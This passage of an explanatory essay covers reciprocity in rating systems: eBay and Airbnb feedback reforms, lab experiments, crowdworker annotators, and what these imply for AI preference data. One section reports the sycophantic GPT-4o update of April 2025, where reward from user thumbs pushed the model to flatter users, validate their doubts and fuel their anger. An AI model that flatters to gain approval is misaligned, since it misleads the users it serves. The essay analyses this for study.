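Bolton and colleagues were also advising eBay on how to reduce retaliation. One option was to make ratings blind, hiding each trader's rating from the other until both had rated or the deadline had passed. This would stop traders from answering a complaint with one of their own, but also from inviting praise by giving it first. The other option was to keep the open ratings and add a separate one that only buyers could give and that sellers could not trace. Unhappy buyers might then praise a seller in the open rating and give their real opinion in the separate one, which could confuse newcomers.

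MercadoLivre, eBay's market in Brazil, hid ratings for 21 days. Buyers there left problematic ratings 18.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% on eBay's US site, but they may simply have had more to complain about, such as the postal service. Participation didn't seem to suffer, since 71% of buyers and 88% of sellers rated.

RentACoder, a marketplace for programming jobs, switched from open to blind ratings in 2005. After the switch, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Programmers received significantly fewer ratings, while their clients received slightly more. Average ratings didn't change significantly for either group, so there is little evidence from this site that blind ratings made people harsher. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rated, sellers reported receiving ratings for about 41% of sales, far below the rate on eBay.

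Bolton and colleagues therefore built a small market in a laboratory in Cologne, with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, one seller offered an item to three bidders, who each valued it at between 100 and 300 units of play money. After the auction the seller chose a quality q between 0 and 1. At price p, and with a winning bidder who valued a perfect item at v, the payoffs were

seller: p - 100q
buyer: qv - p

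Suppose the price is 180 and the buyer values a perfect item at 250. If the seller ships a perfect item, the seller earns 80 and the buyer 70. If the seller ships a worthless one, the seller earns 180 and the buyer loses 180. At 60% quality, the seller earns 120 and the buyer loses 30.

The buyer and seller could then each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, at a cost of one unit. Participants took turns buying and selling, and future bidders saw a seller's combined score from both roles. A bad rating received as a buyer would therefore hurt a student later when selling.

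In Bolton and colleagues' experiment, the computer took the buyer's payment automatically, so buyers had no way to misbehave. The researchers could therefore treat every bad rating a seller gave a buyer as retaliation, whereas on eBay some of these ratings may be deserved.

One third of the students traded under open ratings. If only one side rated at first, the other saw that rating and could respond. Another third used blind ratings, which both sides gave at the same time. The rest used open ratings plus a five-point quality rating that only the buyer could give and that the seller could not see when deciding how to rate.

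| | Open | Blind | Open plus buyer-only rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who rated | about 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who rated | about 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two sides' ratings | 0.680 | 0.411 | 0.759 |
| Gain in efficiency over the open market | | 16% (p = 0.320) | 27% (p = 0.027) |

The open market reproduced the pattern on eBay. The correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings was 0.901 when the seller rated after seeing the buyer's rating, and 0.359 when both rated at the first opportunity.

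Blind ratings cut sellers' participation nearly in half, mostly by removing the ratings sellers gave in reply to buyers. In the open market, sellers rated before seeing the buyer's rating in about 36% of sales and after seeing it in another 24%. In the blind market they rated in 34% of sales, so they gave unprompted ratings nearly as often as in the open market.

Losing sellers' ratings of buyers removed little information in this experiment, because buyers could do nothing that other sellers needed to be warned about. The loss would have been more serious on eBay, where some winning bidders never paid. In the experiment, the fall in how often buyers rated sellers, from about 80% to 68%, matters more, because future bidders could use those ratings to see which sellers to avoid.

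The buyers who did rate were more candid in the two redesigned markets. After allowing for quality and price, Bolton and colleagues found them about 8 percentage points more likely to leave a neutral or negative rating there than in the open market. Buyers in all three markets praised perfect items and complained about nearly worthless ones, but those in the open market judged items of between 40% and 99% quality more leniently.

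Scores became more informative as a result. A seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of shipping an item of at least 90% quality in the open market, and about an 80% chance in either redesigned market. A buyer who cared only about average profit needed a score of at least 6 to trust a seller in the open market, but only a score of 1 in the other two. The lower threshold would make it easier for new sellers to get started.

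Better information should give sellers a reason to ship better goods. Sellers did ship better goods under the buyer-only rating, and that market captured 27% more of the possible gains from trade than the open one. The blind market's improvements over the open one were smaller and not statistically significant. However, each design had only eight independent groups of traders, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from blindness. It could also have missed a weakness, because nobody in the laboratory could delay the publication of feedback. Under a blind system on eBay, a dishonest seller could have kept a complaint hidden by staying silent until the deadline, and gone on cheating in the meantime.

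The experiment also helps explain why sellers retaliate. On eBay, retaliation could benefit a seller because later buyers could see it in the seller's record and take it as a warning, and because the seller could offer to withdraw the bad rating if the buyer did the same. In the laboratory, sellers could not build a reputation for retaliating, because bidders saw their scores but not how they had treated complainers. Sellers still paid a unit to punish buyers. A desire to reciprocate is therefore enough to produce the pattern, but eBay's sellers may also have had strategic reasons, and the two motives can't be distinguished from the ratings alone.

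### What happened when eBay changed the rules

eBay chose to add the buyer-only rating. It tried the new system in several countries from March 2007 and introduced it worldwide in May. Besides the usual public rating, buyers could now give a seller between one and five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay published only the averages, and only after a seller had received at least ten ratings, so sellers couldn't tell which buyer had given which stars.

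Some buyers used the stars to complain in secret. About 15% of buyers whose stars averaged 1, the lowest possible, left a positive public rating for the same sale, as did 30% of those whose stars averaged 2. Very low stars were rare, so these hidden complaints did not make sellers' star averages contradict their public records overall. The frequency, timing and correlation of public ratings also changed little.

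The stars also made it possible to compare buyers who were equally dissatisfied. When a buyer gave one star and a negative public rating, the seller gave a negative rating in return 46.8% of the time. When a buyer gave one star but a positive public rating, the seller gave a negative rating only 0.4% of the time. A bad sale alone can hardly explain this difference, since both groups of buyers gave the lowest stars. Buyers who complained publicly may have had angrier exchanges with the seller beforehand, which could explain part of it. But together with the laboratory results, the difference is strong evidence that sellers were reacting to the public complaint itself.

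In January 2008 eBay announced that buyers were "more afraid than ever to leave honest, accurate feedback" and that sellers were leaving retaliatory ratings eight times as often as buyers. From May 2008 sellers could leave buyers only a positive rating or none at all. Sellers could no longer retaliate, but they could still give praise in the hope of getting it back. They also could no longer use ratings to warn one another about buyers who didn't pay. Bolton and colleagues had already come across anecdotes about buyers blackmailing sellers with the threat of a bad rating, and the new rule left sellers with one less defence against this.

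Klein and colleagues studied how the 2008 change affected sellers' behaviour. They followed about 15,000 eBay users from July 2006 to July 2009 and used the anonymous stars to measure service. The rules for giving stars stayed the same in 2008, so a rise in star ratings should mean buyers were getting better service.

One complication was that eBay published each seller's stars as an average over the previous twelve months. A sudden improvement would therefore appear as a slow climb. Klein and colleagues dealt with this by relating the published average to the share of ratings that dated from after the change:

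published average = seller's usual level + b × share of ratings from after the change

Here b is the change in the typical new rating. If a seller's usual level is 4.70, b is 0.06 and half of the ratings in the average are new, the published average should be 4.73. Comparing each seller with their own earlier record also keeps the result from rising just because bad sellers leave.

They estimated b at 0.058, which raised the average from 4.706 to 4.764. The effect is the same as if about six buyers in a hundred had each given one more star in every category. Because most sellers had similar scores, this rise would have moved a seller from roughly the 40th percentile to the 60th. Scores rose by 0.090 for sellers below the median and by 0.032 for those above it.

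Sellers did not leave the market any faster after the change, even those with poor scores. Klein and colleagues conclude that the bad sellers mostly chose to behave better. That was probably not very hard, since 43% of the 470 negative comments they read from before the change mentioned poor communication and 38% mentioned an item that never arrived. The findings apply mainly to active sellers, because eBay showed no star average for anyone with fewer than ten star ratings in a year.

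Buyers could already complain through the stars, but the public ratings were more prominent, which may explain why sellers reacted so strongly to the change in them. Recent public ratings appeared with a seller's listings, together with the comments, so a new complaint was visible at once, whereas a single low star rating was shown only as part of an average. Right after the change, the share of positive public ratings fell by about 0.7 percentage points among users who were mainly sellers, then recovered. It didn't fall among users who were mainly buyers. This pattern is what we would expect if buyers first reported bad service that they would previously have kept quiet about, and sellers then improved.

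The study's main weakness is that the new rule applied to all sellers at once, so Klein and colleagues had no similar market without the change to compare with eBay. In 2008, eBay also changed how it displayed auctions and gave discounts to some high-volume sellers, and the economy worsened. They considered whether these events explained the rise in scores and judged it unlikely. Scores had hardly risen before May 2008, which is evidence against a general drift towards generosity. But when they allowed for time trends, the estimated effect up to the end of September shrank to 0.017, while the effect after September remained at 0.059. A larger share of the estimated improvement therefore came after September, when other causes had had time to act.

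Buyers might also have given higher star ratings because they could now complain in public. If buyers with complaints had stopped leaving star ratings, the number of star ratings per public rating should have fallen, but it rose slightly. Some buyers who had already complained in public could still have given three stars where they would once have given two.

*Reciprocity in Online Markets* (Ye, 2013) comes closer to having a comparison group, because it compares sellers who had exploited eBay's rule on mutual withdrawal of ratings with sellers who had not. The first group answered a buyer's complaint with a negative rating, then offered to withdraw it if the buyer withdrew theirs, which let poor sellers pass for good ones. After eBay ended mutual withdrawal in May 2008, the sellers who had used this tactic improved their service significantly.

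Both groups faced the same economy and most of the same changes to the site, so general trends are a less likely explanation here. As the theory predicts, the sellers who lost the most from the ban also had the most to gain from changing their behavior. But they had chosen to behave as they did before the ban, and may have differed from other sellers in ways that affected how they responded to eBay's other reforms. Their improvement is also evidence that much of their earlier retaliation was strategic, because sellers who had retaliated only out of anger would have had less reason to improve their service when eBay closed the loophole. Even those sellers, though, would have wanted to avoid complaints that they could no longer erase.

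### Hidden reviews on Airbnb

Airbnb, where people rent homes and rooms to travellers, faced the same problem. Hosts and guests review each other, and a guest with a bad review may find it harder to book. Until mid-2014, each review appeared as soon as it was submitted. Hospitality Net reported that hosts and guests worried about receiving an unfairly critical review in response to an honest one. Airbnb could not easily follow eBay and forbid hosts to criticise guests, because hosts need to know whether a guest has behaved badly in other people's homes.

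Its solution was to hide both reviews until both sides had written one or the review period had ended. *Engineering Trust* had tested a similar rule in the laboratory, but Airbnb tested its rule on real customers. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, analysed stays that ended between 10 May and 12 June 2014. Airbnb had randomly assigned some listings to the new rule and left others under the old one. The two groups were similar beforehand in price, length of stay, number of earlier reviews and other respects, so later differences between them are good evidence of the rule's effects.

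Hiding the reviews reduced retaliation and positive reciprocity, and slightly lowered ratings. The share of guests' reviews with five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share with negative text rose from 13% to 14%, as measured by a program trained to recognise complaints from the wording of earlier reviews. About 3% of hosts' reviews of guests contained negative text under either rule, with an increase of less than 0.2 percentage points. Fear of retaliation therefore contributed to the shortage of criticism on Airbnb, but was probably not the main reason for it.

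More candid ratings made scores more informative in the laboratory, but on Airbnb, Fradkin and colleagues found no measurable reduction in adverse selection, the problem of poor-quality hosts staying in business because guests cannot tell them apart from good ones. Only one review in a hundred changed from five stars to a lower rating, so most listings looked much the same as before. The eBay studies found improvements in a different outcome, sellers' effort, after the rule change took away sellers' power to retaliate altogether.

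Blind reviewing raised the total number of reviews on Airbnb, whereas in the laboratory it had cut the number of ratings from both sides. Fradkin and colleagues suggest that Airbnb users were curious to read what the other side had written about them, or wanted their own review to appear sooner. In the Cologne experiment, both traders rated at the same moment, so neither could write a rating in order to reveal one that was waiting.

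The timing of the reviews supports this explanation. Under the new rule, guests became 39% more likely to review within a day of the host's review, and hosts became 74% more likely to review within a day of the guest's. A tighter deadline might explain part of this increase. *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021), a paper on Airbnb's review system, notes that the hidden reviews came with a limit of 14 days after checkout, down from 30. But the increase remained when Fradkin and colleagues compared first reviews written the same number of days after checkout. When Airbnb extended the rule to every listing in July 2014, reviewing in the former comparison group quickly rose to match the rest.

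A site can therefore stop traders from answering each other's praise and complaints without necessarily losing ratings, if it gives them another reason to write. The reason Airbnb gave guests still depended on two people having dealt with each other. Guests hurried to write because they wanted to find out what their host had written about them.

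## Reciprocity when the thing rated is an AI answer

### Four conditions for exchanging ratings

Four things had to be true for eBay traders to answer each other's praise and complaints: the person being rated could rate back, the rater cared about the rating they might get in return, the person being rated knew who had left each rating, and one side could see the other's rating before leaving their own.

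When marketplaces have removed one of these conditions, as eBay did with anonymous stars and Airbnb did with hidden reviews, reciprocity has usually weakened.

| | Can the rated party rate back? | Does its rating matter to the rater? | Can it identify the rater? | Can one side see the other's rating first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open eBay ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided ratings, which only buyers give | No | n/a | Often | n/a |
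| Paid preference labels | No, but the employer can judge the annotator | The employer's judgment does | The employer can | The employer sees the label first |
| Anonymous side-by-side votes | No | n/a | No | n/a |
| Thumbs in a chatbot | No | n/a | The company often can | n/a |

In ordinary preference labelling, the model that wrote an answer never rates the person who judged it, so the value of a rating expected in return (r in the participation condition) is zero.

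Motives similar to reciprocity could still influence the labels. An annotator may try to please their employer, a visitor to a voting site may want to give something back for free access to good models, and a chatbot user may feel that a helpful program deserves praise.

### Annotators and the employers who judge them

Much of the research on how employers judge annotators comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where employers post small tasks and workers do them for a fee. Irani and Silberman (2013) explain in *Turkopticon* that employers see the work before deciding whether to pay, and can keep work they reject without paying for it. Each rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating, the percentage of their tasks that employers have accepted. Employers use this rating to decide who may take their tasks.

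One rejected batch can lower a worker's approval rating for a long time. A worker who has completed 200 tasks with four rejections has an approval rating of 98%. If one employer then rejects a batch of 20, the worker has 24 rejections in 220 tasks, and the rating drops to 89%. Getting back to 98% would take another 980 tasks without a single rejection.

Workers' standing on a platform has also determined who supplies preference labels. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that for a 2022 dataset, Anthropic's researchers mainly hired American workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, then looked for the most prolific among them.

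An annotator who fears rejection has a reason to guess what the employer wants. Irani and Silberman describe employers who give the same item to several workers and throw out answers that differ from the majority's. Suppose an employer pays 50 cents for a preference label, but only if it matches the majority of three annotators. One annotator prefers answer B and thinks each of the other two has an 80% chance of choosing A. If she honestly chooses B, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that both of the others choose A and she goes unpaid, so she can expect to earn 18 cents on average. If she chooses A instead, she goes unpaid only if both of the others choose B, a 4% chance, so her average rises to 48 cents.

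If half of the people who prefer B choose A to match the majority, a true preference of 80% for A will appear in the data as 90%. The fitted reward gap then grows from 1.4 to 2.2, and the reward model overestimates how much people agree. Inattentive annotators who pick at random have the opposite effect and shrink the gap.

An annotator's incentive to match the majority depends on how the employer checks the work. Anthropic's researchers reported that on one project they did not filter annotators by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. Those annotators therefore had little to gain from matching the majority, although they may not have known this.

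Workers on Mechanical Turk think about rejection. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed 1,092 comments that 391 American workers had made on the site's terms, and 437 of the comments dealt with rejection. Workers complained that employers had unclear standards and often gave no reason for refusing to pay. Many therefore looked for short tasks with obvious criteria. One used a character counter to write 50 characters more than the minimum. Another, describing the hours workers put in, said that "much of that work is research into avoiding unfair rejections".

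The number of comments doesn't tell us how common rejection is, because the researchers asked about terms that cover it. Irani and Silberman's survey has a similar weakness. Of 67 workers, 35 said employers regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, but the survey asked them to propose a workers' bill of rights, which invites grievances. *Boomerang* (2019), a paper on reputation systems for crowdwork, notes that approval ratings on Mechanical Turk are often above 97% regardless of the quality of the work. Employers' verdicts are almost as uniformly positive as eBay ratings were. As with retaliation on eBay, the threat of rejection may still affect workers who rarely experience it, because they take care to avoid it.

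Workers' attitudes to pay suggest that they would often avoid risk. In the survey behind *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), annotators preferred reliable, reasonable payments to very high but uncertain ones. In *Taking Rejection Personally* (2018), an ethical analysis of the system, Johnstone and Tate conclude that workers also have little chance to contest a rejection.

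But nearly all of this evidence concerns crowdwork in general. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines whether strain at work could alter people's preference labels. It finds that most evidence on working conditions comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little from preference ranking. Annotators could plausibly be choosing the answer they think a reviewer wants, but these studies don't show how often that happens.

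Workers can also rate employers. Irani and Silberman built Turkopticon, a browser extension that shows workers' reviews of an employer beside that employer's tasks. Workers score employers on how well and how quickly they pay, how fairly they accept or reject work, and how they respond to messages. The designers partly hid reviewers' email addresses because they expected workers to fear retaliation, and some workers later confirmed that they did. Employers tried to post favourable reviews of themselves.

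A programming error once broke a task that McInnis and colleagues had posted. Within minutes, 36 workers had emailed them, and the researchers' Turkopticon scores, which come from workers' reviews, had plummeted. They withdrew the task and answered every worker, and by the end of the day their scores were higher than before.

Turkopticon gives workers and employers something close to eBay's mutual ratings, with some protection against retaliation. But these ratings are about the job, and giving a stingy employer a low score gives a worker no reason to prefer answer A to answer B. The employer's power over the worker is more likely to bias preference labels, by leading the worker to choose the answer they think the employer will accept.

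### Free access in return for votes

Visitors to a site like Chatbot Arena might see voting as a fair return for free answers from strong models. They get both answers before they vote and can leave without voting, so a visitor who votes out of gratitude is repaying a gift.

This kind of gratitude could increase the number of votes without affecting which model wins. The site gets a vote whether the visitor chooses A or B, so a visitor who is grateful to the site has no reason to favour either. On eBay, by contrast, traders exchanged praise for praise, which pushed ratings upwards. A visitor who is grateful to a particular developer would have to recognise its model from the answer to favour it, because the site hides the models' names.

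A site could instead require a vote before it accepts another prompt. Access would then be a reward for voting, and visitors would be tempted, as paid annotators are, to skip the reading. The site would collect more votes, but some would come from visitors who clicked on either answer just to continue, and those votes would contain no information about the answers.

### Courtesy towards machines

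Long before modern chatbots, researchers studied whether people return favours to machines. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, gave 76 people two tasks that seemed unrelated. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web and gave people either very useful or mediocre information. In the second, people could help a computer by making as many colour comparisons on its screen as they liked, supposedly so that it could build a palette to match human perception. Half the participants used the same computer for both tasks, and half moved to an identical one.

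Among the people who had received useful information, those who stayed at the same computer made an average of 11.0 comparisons and spent 104 seconds on the task, while those who moved made 5.9 and spent 60 seconds. People also retaliated. Those who had received mediocre information made more mistakes if they stayed at the same computer than if they moved.

Fogg and Nass also report better work from people who were returning a favour, who got an average of 4.47 comparisons right, against 3.19 for those who had moved. But the people returning a favour had attempted nearly twice as many. If the scores cover all the comparisons people made, they got about 41% right, while those who had moved got about 54% right. Reciprocity clearly made people help more, but it may not have made them more careful.

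A chatbot user who has just received a good answer is in a similar position to the people who stayed at the helpful computer. Those people gave the computer their time but didn't have to rate its information. In an earlier experiment from Nass's group, published in 1994, a computer taught people some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. People then rated it 5.6 on average if they answered on that computer, and 4.5 if they answered on an identical one in another room. They seemed to avoid criticising the computer when they were answering on it.

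Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated this experiment with 132 people, compared with about 20 in the original. The average score was 5.7 on both computers. Heyselaar suggests that people treated computers politely only while such machines were new. If so, politeness to chatbots may fade too. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people now assume all computers are connected and so were polite to both. The scores on both machines were close to the original "polite" score of 5.6, which fits this explanation, but students thirty years later may just have liked the lesson more. Heyselaar did not repeat the colour experiment, so we don't know whether people would still do extra work for a helpful desktop computer.

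Experiments with money show more precisely when people treat a machine as they would a person. For *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (2023), von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis recruited 1,198 Americans online. In one of their games, a partner first made a kind or unkind move, and the participant then chose between two ways of dividing money. The partner was either a person or a machine, and the researchers varied what they told participants about who would receive the machine's earnings.

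Von Schenk and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much weight participants put on the partner's earnings. A kind move by a human partner added 0.13 to this weight, and the result was similar for a machine whose earnings went to a person. The effect disappeared when nobody received the machine's earnings or the instructions didn't mention them. But even an unkind move by a human partner added 0.10, so most of the 0.13 looks like general goodwill, with only a small part due to the kindness.

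A chatbot's earnings go to the company that runs it, but users may prefer not to think about this. Among participants who were told nothing about who received the machine's earnings, 42% said afterwards that nobody did. Only 18% said so in a separate group that read the same instructions but had no money at stake. Believing that nobody would lose out made it easier to be selfish, and a user who doesn't want to bother rating an answer could use the same excuse.

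People in different countries also treat machines differently. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which the first player could trust the second with a larger sum. The second player could then split it, leaving both with 70 points, or keep 100 and leave the first with nothing. In the United States, 75% of players returned a human's trust but only 34% returned an AI's. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among players who exploited an AI, the Japanese rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the Americans rated theirs at 0.7.

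A developer that pools clicks from many countries could therefore mistake a difference in manners for a difference in answer quality. The size of any such effect is hard to predict from a game. Returning trust cost a Japanese player 60 yen, while clicking thumbs-up takes almost no effort, so people who wouldn't give up money for a machine might still click.

A machine's behaviour also affects how much people cooperate with it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with an agent built on a language model before deciding whether to cooperate with it. They cooperated about as much with agents that acted fairly as with other people, but less with agents that always cooperated. A chatbot that helps everyone, however they treat it, may get less in return than a person would.

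Users often thank chatbots in real conversations. According to *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), thanks usually came in the user's last message and became more common as conversations went on. Some people are therefore polite to a program, but we can't tell from this whether they also click thumbs-up, or whether they would do so for a poor answer.

How much courtesy could distort the data also depends on the format. Suppose politeness adds 0.5 to a person's rating of any answer. More answers would then get a thumbs-up, including some mediocre ones. In a comparison, though, both answers get the same bonus:

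(r_A + 0.5) - (r_B + 0.5) = r_A - r_B

If politeness raises a rater's scores for two answers equally, the gap between the scores stays the same, and so does the predicted preference. Politeness changes the comparison only if one answer brings out more of it than the other, as an answer that compliments the user might.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the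 next day.

OpenAI had trained the model with several reward signals. The update added the one based on thumbs clicks and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI initially judged that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably made the problem worse.

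A useful signal can make training favour flattery if it is weighted too heavily. Suppose a blunt, accurate answer scores 2.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on the reward from thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 1.4 and 1.0. If the thumbs reward counts for half as much as the main one, the blunt answer scores higher overall, by 2.1 to 1.9. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 2.4 to 2.2, even though users' opinions of both answers are unchanged. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used or a test of the thumbs signal by itself, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

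OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on what users liked. It tested the update on a small group of users and looked at what they clicked, which of two answers they chose and how they used the product. These results were favourable, as were most of its automated tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

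Comparing answers side by side doesn't solve this problem. If two answers are equally good but one flatters the user, and flattery is worth 0.4 to the average user, the flattering answer will win about 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices will learn to add 0.4 for flattery. Each user's bias is mild, but the language model can increase its reward by flattering the user in every answer.

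A liking for praise is enough to explain why users gave ChatGPT a thumbs-up when it praised them. A user who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up for that reason alone, with no thought of repaying the model. The exchange resembles eBay, where traders praised each other and everyone's record improved, but the ChatGPT user receives no rating in return, and any extra flattery in a later version goes to everyone.

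OpenAI's account can't entirely rule out gratitude, since a click looks the same whether the rater is grateful or pleased. Researchers could separate the two by adapting Fogg and Nass's design. They would have one chatbot flatter people, then ask those people to do tedious work for either that chatbot or a different one. People who felt they owed the first chatbot something should do more work for it, while those who merely enjoyed the compliments would have less reason to care which chatbot they were helping.

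When paid annotators judge answers to somebody else's prompt, they may find compliments meant for that person less appealing than the user would, or even irritating. They could still favour answers that agree with their own opinions. OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT's users and doesn't measure either effect in annotators.

Whatever the motive, flattery can do more harm in AI training than it did on eBay. Undeserved praise between eBay traders made the record less accurate but did not itself change the goods being sold. When a developer trains a model on users' clicks, the praise changes the model, and the next version gives users more of whatever made them click.

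## Warm glow and the other private rewards of rating

Reciprocity explains only some of eBay's ratings. Jian and colleagues estimated that traders rated only in reply about a fifth of the time, and rated without waiting for the other side far more often. Some of those who didn't wait hoped for praise in return. Others may have wanted to help strangers, or enjoyed the feeling of having helped. Economists distinguish these last two motives because they lead to different behaviour once a seller already has plenty of ratings.

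### Pure altruism and warm glow

The distinction comes from research on charity. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, describes a donor's well-being with a function of three things:

U(x, G, g)

Here x is what a donor spends on themselves, G is the total supply of the public good, and g is the donor's own gift. The gift counts twice, on its own and as part of G. On eBay, x would include the trader's time, G would be all the ratings of a seller, and g would be the trader's own rating.

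A pure altruist cares about their own consumption (x) and the total amount of the public good (G), but gets nothing extra from their own contribution (g) and is just as happy if somebody else provides the good. A person moved only by warm glow cares about x and g but not G. Andreoni calls people who care about all three impure altruists. "Warm glow" is a loose label, because social pressure, guilt or sympathy can also make people value the act of giving.

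A donor who can give any amount will keep giving until

value of one more dollar in x = value of one more dollar in G + value of one more dollar in g

For a pure altruist, the last term is zero. Suppose such a person gives $100 to a charity, and the government then taxes them $10 and gives it to the same charity. They will cut their gift to $90, which leaves their own spending and the charity's income unchanged. A donor who feels some warm glow will cut the gift by less than $10, because paying a tax doesn't feel like giving.

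Andreoni showed that pure altruism also implies that the share of people who contribute should shrink towards zero as the population grows. This makes the theory a poor description of large charities such as the American Red Cross, and of eBay, where most buyers left ratings.

### A seller with 5 ratings and a seller with 5,000

Suppose a satisfied buyer values the ratings of a seller at 40 × ln(G + 1) cents, where G is the number of ratings. The logarithm makes each new rating worth less than the one before. If the seller already has n ratings, another one adds

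40 × ln((n + 2) / (n + 1)) cents

This comes to 6.2 cents with 5 existing ratings and 0.008 cents with 5,000. If rating takes 5 cents' worth of time, buyers with different motives will behave as follows.

| Buyer | Seller with 5 ratings | Seller with 5,000 ratings | Stops when the seller has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist | Rates | Stays silent | 7 ratings |
| Altruist who also gets 4 cents of warm glow | Rates | Stays silent | 39 ratings |
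| No altruism, 6 cents of warm glow | Rates | Rates | Never stops |

Real ratings may lose their value even faster, according to Resnick and Zeckhauser's formula for predicting trouble. For a seller with no complaints, the sixth positive rating lowers the next buyer's risk more than 20,000 times as much as the 5,001st does. Even if a seller with 5,000 ratings had a thousand times as many customers as a seller with five, the smaller seller's next rating would do more good in total.

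This test works only for praise, since a first complaint is informative however many positive ratings the seller has. A pure altruist who received a broken item from the seller with 5,000 ratings would still have a good reason to report it.

The test is also better at ruling out pure altruism than at ruling out warm glow. If satisfied buyers rate both sellers equally often, a wish to inform others can't be their main reason, but warm glow, habit or the hope of a return rating could explain the pattern equally well. If they rate the newcomer more often, they may be altruists, or they may get less pleasure from repeating what 5,000 people have already said.

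### Weighing the motives on eBay

Dellarocas, Fan and Wood (2004) compared traders' motives for rating in *Self-Interest, Reciprocity, and Participation in Online Reputation Systems*, using about 51,000 rare-coin auctions on eBay. They found that traders were more likely to rate when they could expect a rating in return, which is evidence of self-interest. But the traders had chosen their own partners, and a partner who seems likely to return a rating may also answer emails and post the coin promptly. Coin collectors may also be more likely than most buyers to buy from the same dealer again.

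Diekmann, Jann and colleagues (2014) test for altruism more directly in *Reputation Formation and the Evolution of Cooperation in Anonymous Online Markets*. They analysed 14,627 auctions of mobile phones and 339,517 auctions of DVDs on eBay's German site, starting in December 2004, when sellers could still leave negative ratings. Both sides rated in about 60% of the phone sales and 80% of the DVD sales, although only about 5% of buyers and sellers dealt with each other again.

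The University of Oxford's *Why shoppers bother to give feedback on eBay traders* reports that satisfied traders were more likely to leave a positive rating if the other trader had fewer ratings already. We would expect this from people who want their rating to make a difference. But participation was so high that many people must have rated sellers who already had long records, and warm glow or reciprocity explains those ratings better than pure altruism.

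Diekmann and colleagues attribute most of the participation to a mixture of altruism and strong reciprocity, a tendency to reward or punish the other person even with nothing to gain. The best evidence for strong reciprocity comes from buyers who rated second, which they did roughly three times in ten. They already had the seller's rating, so a purely selfish buyer had no reason to write one. A few may have been keeping a promise to rate or trying to stop the seller's reminders.

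The comparison between newcomers and established sellers also has weaknesses. A seller with five ratings badly needs a sixth and may pack more carefully, ask for feedback or praise the buyer first, all of which would attract ratings from people who weren't altruists. The University of Oxford acknowledges that strategic motives could also have played a part and are hard to identify from the data.

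Altruism also doesn't easily explain why buyers and sellers both rated more often in the DVD market than in the phone market. A buyer risks more money on a phone, so warnings and reassurance about phone sellers should help others more. The DVD traders may have rated more often because they were more experienced or because more of their sales went smoothly.

### Paying 25 cents to rate a stranger

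Diekmann and colleagues couldn't tell whether buyers who praised a new seller wanted to help the seller or the seller's future customers, because a positive rating helps both. Lafky (2010), in *Three Essays on Online Ratings and Auction Theory*, separated the two motives in a laboratory experiment with 200 students in Pittsburgh.

In each of 20 rounds, the computer formed new groups of five, with two sellers, a first buyer and two later buyers. Each seller chose a quality q from 0 to 10. The first buyer picked a seller without knowing either quality, learned what that seller had supplied, and could give a score from 1 to 5. The later buyers then saw the score, if there was one, and each picked a seller. Every sale paid

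seller: $6.10 - $0.34q
buyer: $0.92q

At a quality of 5 the seller earned $4.40 and the buyer $4.60. At zero the seller earned $6.10 and the buyer nothing.

In about half of the rounds, the sellers received a fixed $6 and could not see the score, so a rating could only help the later buyers. In the other rounds, the later buyers received the fixed $6, so a rating could only reward or punish the seller, by attracting customers or driving them away. Only the first buyer knew which kind of round it was. Scores disappeared at the end of the round and nobody could rate the first buyer, so the first buyer could not hope for a rating in return.

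When rating was free, first buyers rated 88.9% of the time, and it made no significant difference who stood to benefit. In sessions where rating cost 25 cents, they rated only 35.9% of the time, mostly when the seller was very good or very bad.

Altruism explains why they would. If the first buyer stays silent, the later buyers don't know which seller the first buyer tried, so they choose blindly. A rating sends both of them to the better seller. Let q′ be the quality the first buyer expects from the other seller, and β the weight the first buyer gives to later buyers' earnings. Paying for a rating is worthwhile if

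β × 0.92 × |q - q′| > 0.25

This is the participation condition with no warm glow, payment or return rating. For example, a first buyer with a β of 0.1 who expected the other seller to offer a quality of 3.36, the average in these sessions, would rate a seller only if the two qualities differed by more than 2.7. This buyer would report a quality of 0 or of 7 and above, and nothing in between.

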